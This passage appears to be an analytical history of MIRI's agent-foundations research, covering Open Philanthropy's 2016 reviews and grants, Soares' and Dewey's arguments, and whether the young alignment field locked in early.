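Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. However, Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's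 potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable.

### MIRI's replies

MIRI accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" and thought most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was very interesting on its own. *Inductive Coherence* describes how to respect logical relationships, and *Asymptotic Convergence* describes how to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Simple methods for doing one seemed incompatible with simple methods for doing the other, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

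Soares also defended the impractical algorithms. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning described calculations that no computer could carry out in any amount of time, so he considered even a doubly exponential algorithm progress. An adviser had suggested more practical research on a learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how good its situation is. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway.

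Soares traced the deeper disagreement to two questions. He thought that aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research had a better chance than they thought of changing what kind of advanced AI people built first. If he was right about both, slow and abstract work could be worth doing even though it didn't apply to existing systems.

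The reviews are better evidence about the research's influence than about its value, though they can't settle these questions. MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed even if MIRI had made substantial progress. That might excuse the bad reviews, but it also means MIRI didn't expect its papers to persuade other experts without long conversations. An approach that hard to explain is unlikely to spread quickly, even if it is correct.

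### Why the grant followed anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, mostly for reasons that had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been working on risks from AI for years when few others were, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge its research. Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy worried that if MIRI's work turned out to be valuable, few traditional funders would support it.

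Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more technical people into the field and encourage a wider range of ideas. It hoped MIRI's new machine learning agenda would produce better results. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the unusually large amount of time they had spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because of MIRI's earlier influence. It knew of detailed public writing by MIRI about the value alignment problem from as early as 2001, when, it believed, very few others were paying the problem much attention. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that work. The grant therefore shows that an important funder valued MIRI's description of the problem, but it isn't an endorsement of MIRI's mathematical approach.

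Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose an amount similar to what it expected to give strong academic groups, and said the amount reflected MIRI's other contributions as well as its research.

Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI, in 2017, was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy said that an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively, and that it had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical. The positive review suggests that the 2016 reviews depended partly on which results MIRI had finished by then. But one favourable review, even from a distinguished researcher, does not amount to widespread adoption.

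### Dewey's argument

In July 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of agent foundations in the narrow sense. He had often found it hard to get a clear argument for the research from his conversations with MIRI, but thought the best case went like this:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, developers will probably make many mistakes in its design.
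3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Developers should therefore start by working out such an account.

Dewey took this seriously as a case for basic science, because researchers such as Faraday, Maxwell and Turing had found important truths that nobody could have predicted. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories, including AIXI and causal decision theory, didn't adequately describe how an AI should reason.

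In reply, Soares said he would put the third step differently. He thought that choices which seem minor early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later. But he didn't expect every serious flaw to be catastrophic. More often, he thought, the system would not work, or it would be so obviously misaligned that its developers wouldn't release it.

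Dewey's first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems, which he gave about a 25% chance. He couldn't find any case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to design a real AI system or to fix a problem in one. AIXI closely resembled the kind of theory MIRI wanted, and it didn't seem to have been useful in this way, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that it inspired their work.

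His second reason for doubt was that few AI researchers strongly advocated the approach, even among those who had thought carefully about alignment. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did relatively little other alignment research.

He was about 75% confident that some of that other research was more promising, especially work on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. An AI trained in this way might not need a perfect understanding of people. Even with a vague understanding, it would infer that its user wouldn't approve of being killed and would prefer it to ask when unsure. He therefore lowered his estimate for the narrow programme from 20% to 10%, which implies that he expected other work to make the theory unnecessary in about half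 the cases where he thought it could help.

These percentages are one person's judgement, and Dewey said that some parts of his assessment were very likely mistaken. Even with a 10% chance, he wanted the research to continue at about MIRI's existing size, because few other people would do it if MIRI didn't.

### Was MIRI's style the problem?

Researchers might have ignored the narrow topics because of how MIRI presented them. MIRI worked outside universities, wrote in an unusual style and had little experience with machine learning. Soares accepted some of the blame. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote a summary of what he thought MIRI meant, and Soares realized from it that he had failed to get many of his ideas across.

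Dewey thought this kind of problem did explain how philosophers received MIRI's decision theory. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously evaluated it convinced him that it was a significant step forward, but it had surprisingly few advocates in philosophy departments.

He found this explanation less convincing for AI researchers. Most of the reviewers described MIRI's papers accurately and in detail, and some were impressed by Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. If they had simply disliked MIRI, he would have expected vaguer and more dismissive reviews. He also noted that AI researchers had shown much more interest in other MIRI topics, particularly value specification and corrigibility.

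That comparison is the best argument that the topics mattered more than the style, because MIRI promoted all of these topics from outside academia. It isn't conclusive, since value specification and corrigibility may also be easier to explain.

### The ideas that did spread

The 20 technical papers from the donor's review of 2016 show that groups outside MIRI took up some of its topics much more than others. Outside groups wrote one of the six papers on the narrow topics and seven of the eight on value learning and corrigibility. Moving one or two papers between categories wouldn't remove this difference.

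Stuart Russell made value alignment central to his work. His group's off-switch game, Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption, and parts of *Concrete Problems* address problems close to those in MIRI's first agenda.

We can't credit MIRI with all of this. Russell's group used inverse reinforcement learning, which didn't come from MIRI, and Armstrong devised utility indifference at FHI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also brought many of these worries to people who had never read a MIRI paper. There is good evidence that MIRI influenced which problems people worked on, but much less that it influenced how they tried to solve them.

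Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a possible reason for this in an email he wrote before the reviews. Soares published the email with his own reply. People used to joke that an AI should have an off switch but that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it. Armstrong's proposal for utility indifference failed, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because it turned the joke into a problem that people could work on. He expected ideas this simple to win over future graduate students. He thought complicated mathematics was often a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject.

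MIRI also had some influence in the narrow sense, though it was weaker. With a grant from FLI, Kumar was trying to get software based on HOL to reason about its own proofs, but progress was slow because HOL needed more development. The Australian group's work on self-modification was also close to the narrow topics, and FLI had listed several of those topics among its priorities. But Kumar had co-written the original paper with MIRI, and the Australian paper came out of a workshop that MIRI had sponsored. It is hard to find researchers who took up the narrow topics without any help from MIRI.

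### Did the field lock in too early?

A field can become locked in to one approach when that approach succeeds early and newcomers join it because it already has the jobs, money and prestige. Alternatives then get too little support to show whether they are better. If this happened in alignment research, we would expect newcomers to have joined MIRI's programme, its share of the field to have held steady or grown, and rival approaches to have struggled to find funding.

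| Prediction | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers join the leading programme | Partly true: MIRI gained 3 of about 5.3 new full-time equivalents (57%) | False: MIRI gained 1 of about 5.2 (19%) |
| Its share holds or grows | Mixed: its share of dedicated technical staff went from 60% to 58%, but its share of technical spending fell from 100% to 70% | False: the shares fell to 45% and 39% |
| Rivals go unfunded | False: FLI gave nearly all of its $7.1 million to other groups | False: CHAI received $5.56 million and MIRI $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |

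The staff figures are net changes at MIRI, FHI and the companies, so they leave out university researchers. Including the academics FLI funded would make MIRI's share of the newcomers in 2016 even smaller.

For 2015, only the staffing evidence fits lock-in. MIRI was still adding researchers faster than the others combined, but FLI was already funding a wide range of alternatives. By 2016 all three predictions were wrong. MIRI itself was moving part of its team to machine learning, the opposite of what we would expect if it had locked everyone into its original agenda.

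The donor believed that almost nobody else would have done MIRI's work. This also counts against lock-in, because people locked into an approach would keep using it even if the organisation that started it closed.

### Could MIRI's early lead have delayed other work?

These tests don't rule out harm in 2013 and 2014. At the end of 2014, MIRI and FHI had only about five technical researchers between them, three at MIRI. If one or two had spent those years on machine learning experiments, they might have written something like *Concrete Problems* earlier. Such experiments were already possible, since Szegedy and colleagues found their first adversarial examples in 2013.

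We can't tell from MIRI's share in later years whether its choice of topics delayed experimental research. If experimental research took off in 2016 but would have taken off in 2014 had MIRI chosen different topics, MIRI's share would have fallen after 2016 despite the two-year delay. To find out, we would need to know how the field would have developed without MIRI's agenda, and we have no comparable field that developed without it.

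The donor's point about MIRI's work doesn't answer this objection, because even if nobody else would have done that work, the people who did it could have done something else. But some of them might not have worked on alignment at all. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI increased the supply of safety researchers without generally drawing them away from places where they would do more good, such as leading AI labs. It also credited MIRI with inspiring and helping other people who went on to do useful work.

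MIRI might also have slowed the field by putting people off. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had often described the alignment problem in a way that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it. It also thought some researchers were reluctant to work on the risks of advanced AI because they feared being associated with MIRI. This would have reduced other research without leading anyone to adopt agent foundations, so MIRI's share of the small field could have been large partly because it discouraged others from entering.

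Open Philanthropy didn't estimate how many researchers this affected, and the effect may have been smaller than the interest MIRI created. But in 2014 even two or three people would have mattered. With five researchers in the field, three more outside MIRI would have reduced MIRI's share from 60% to 38%.
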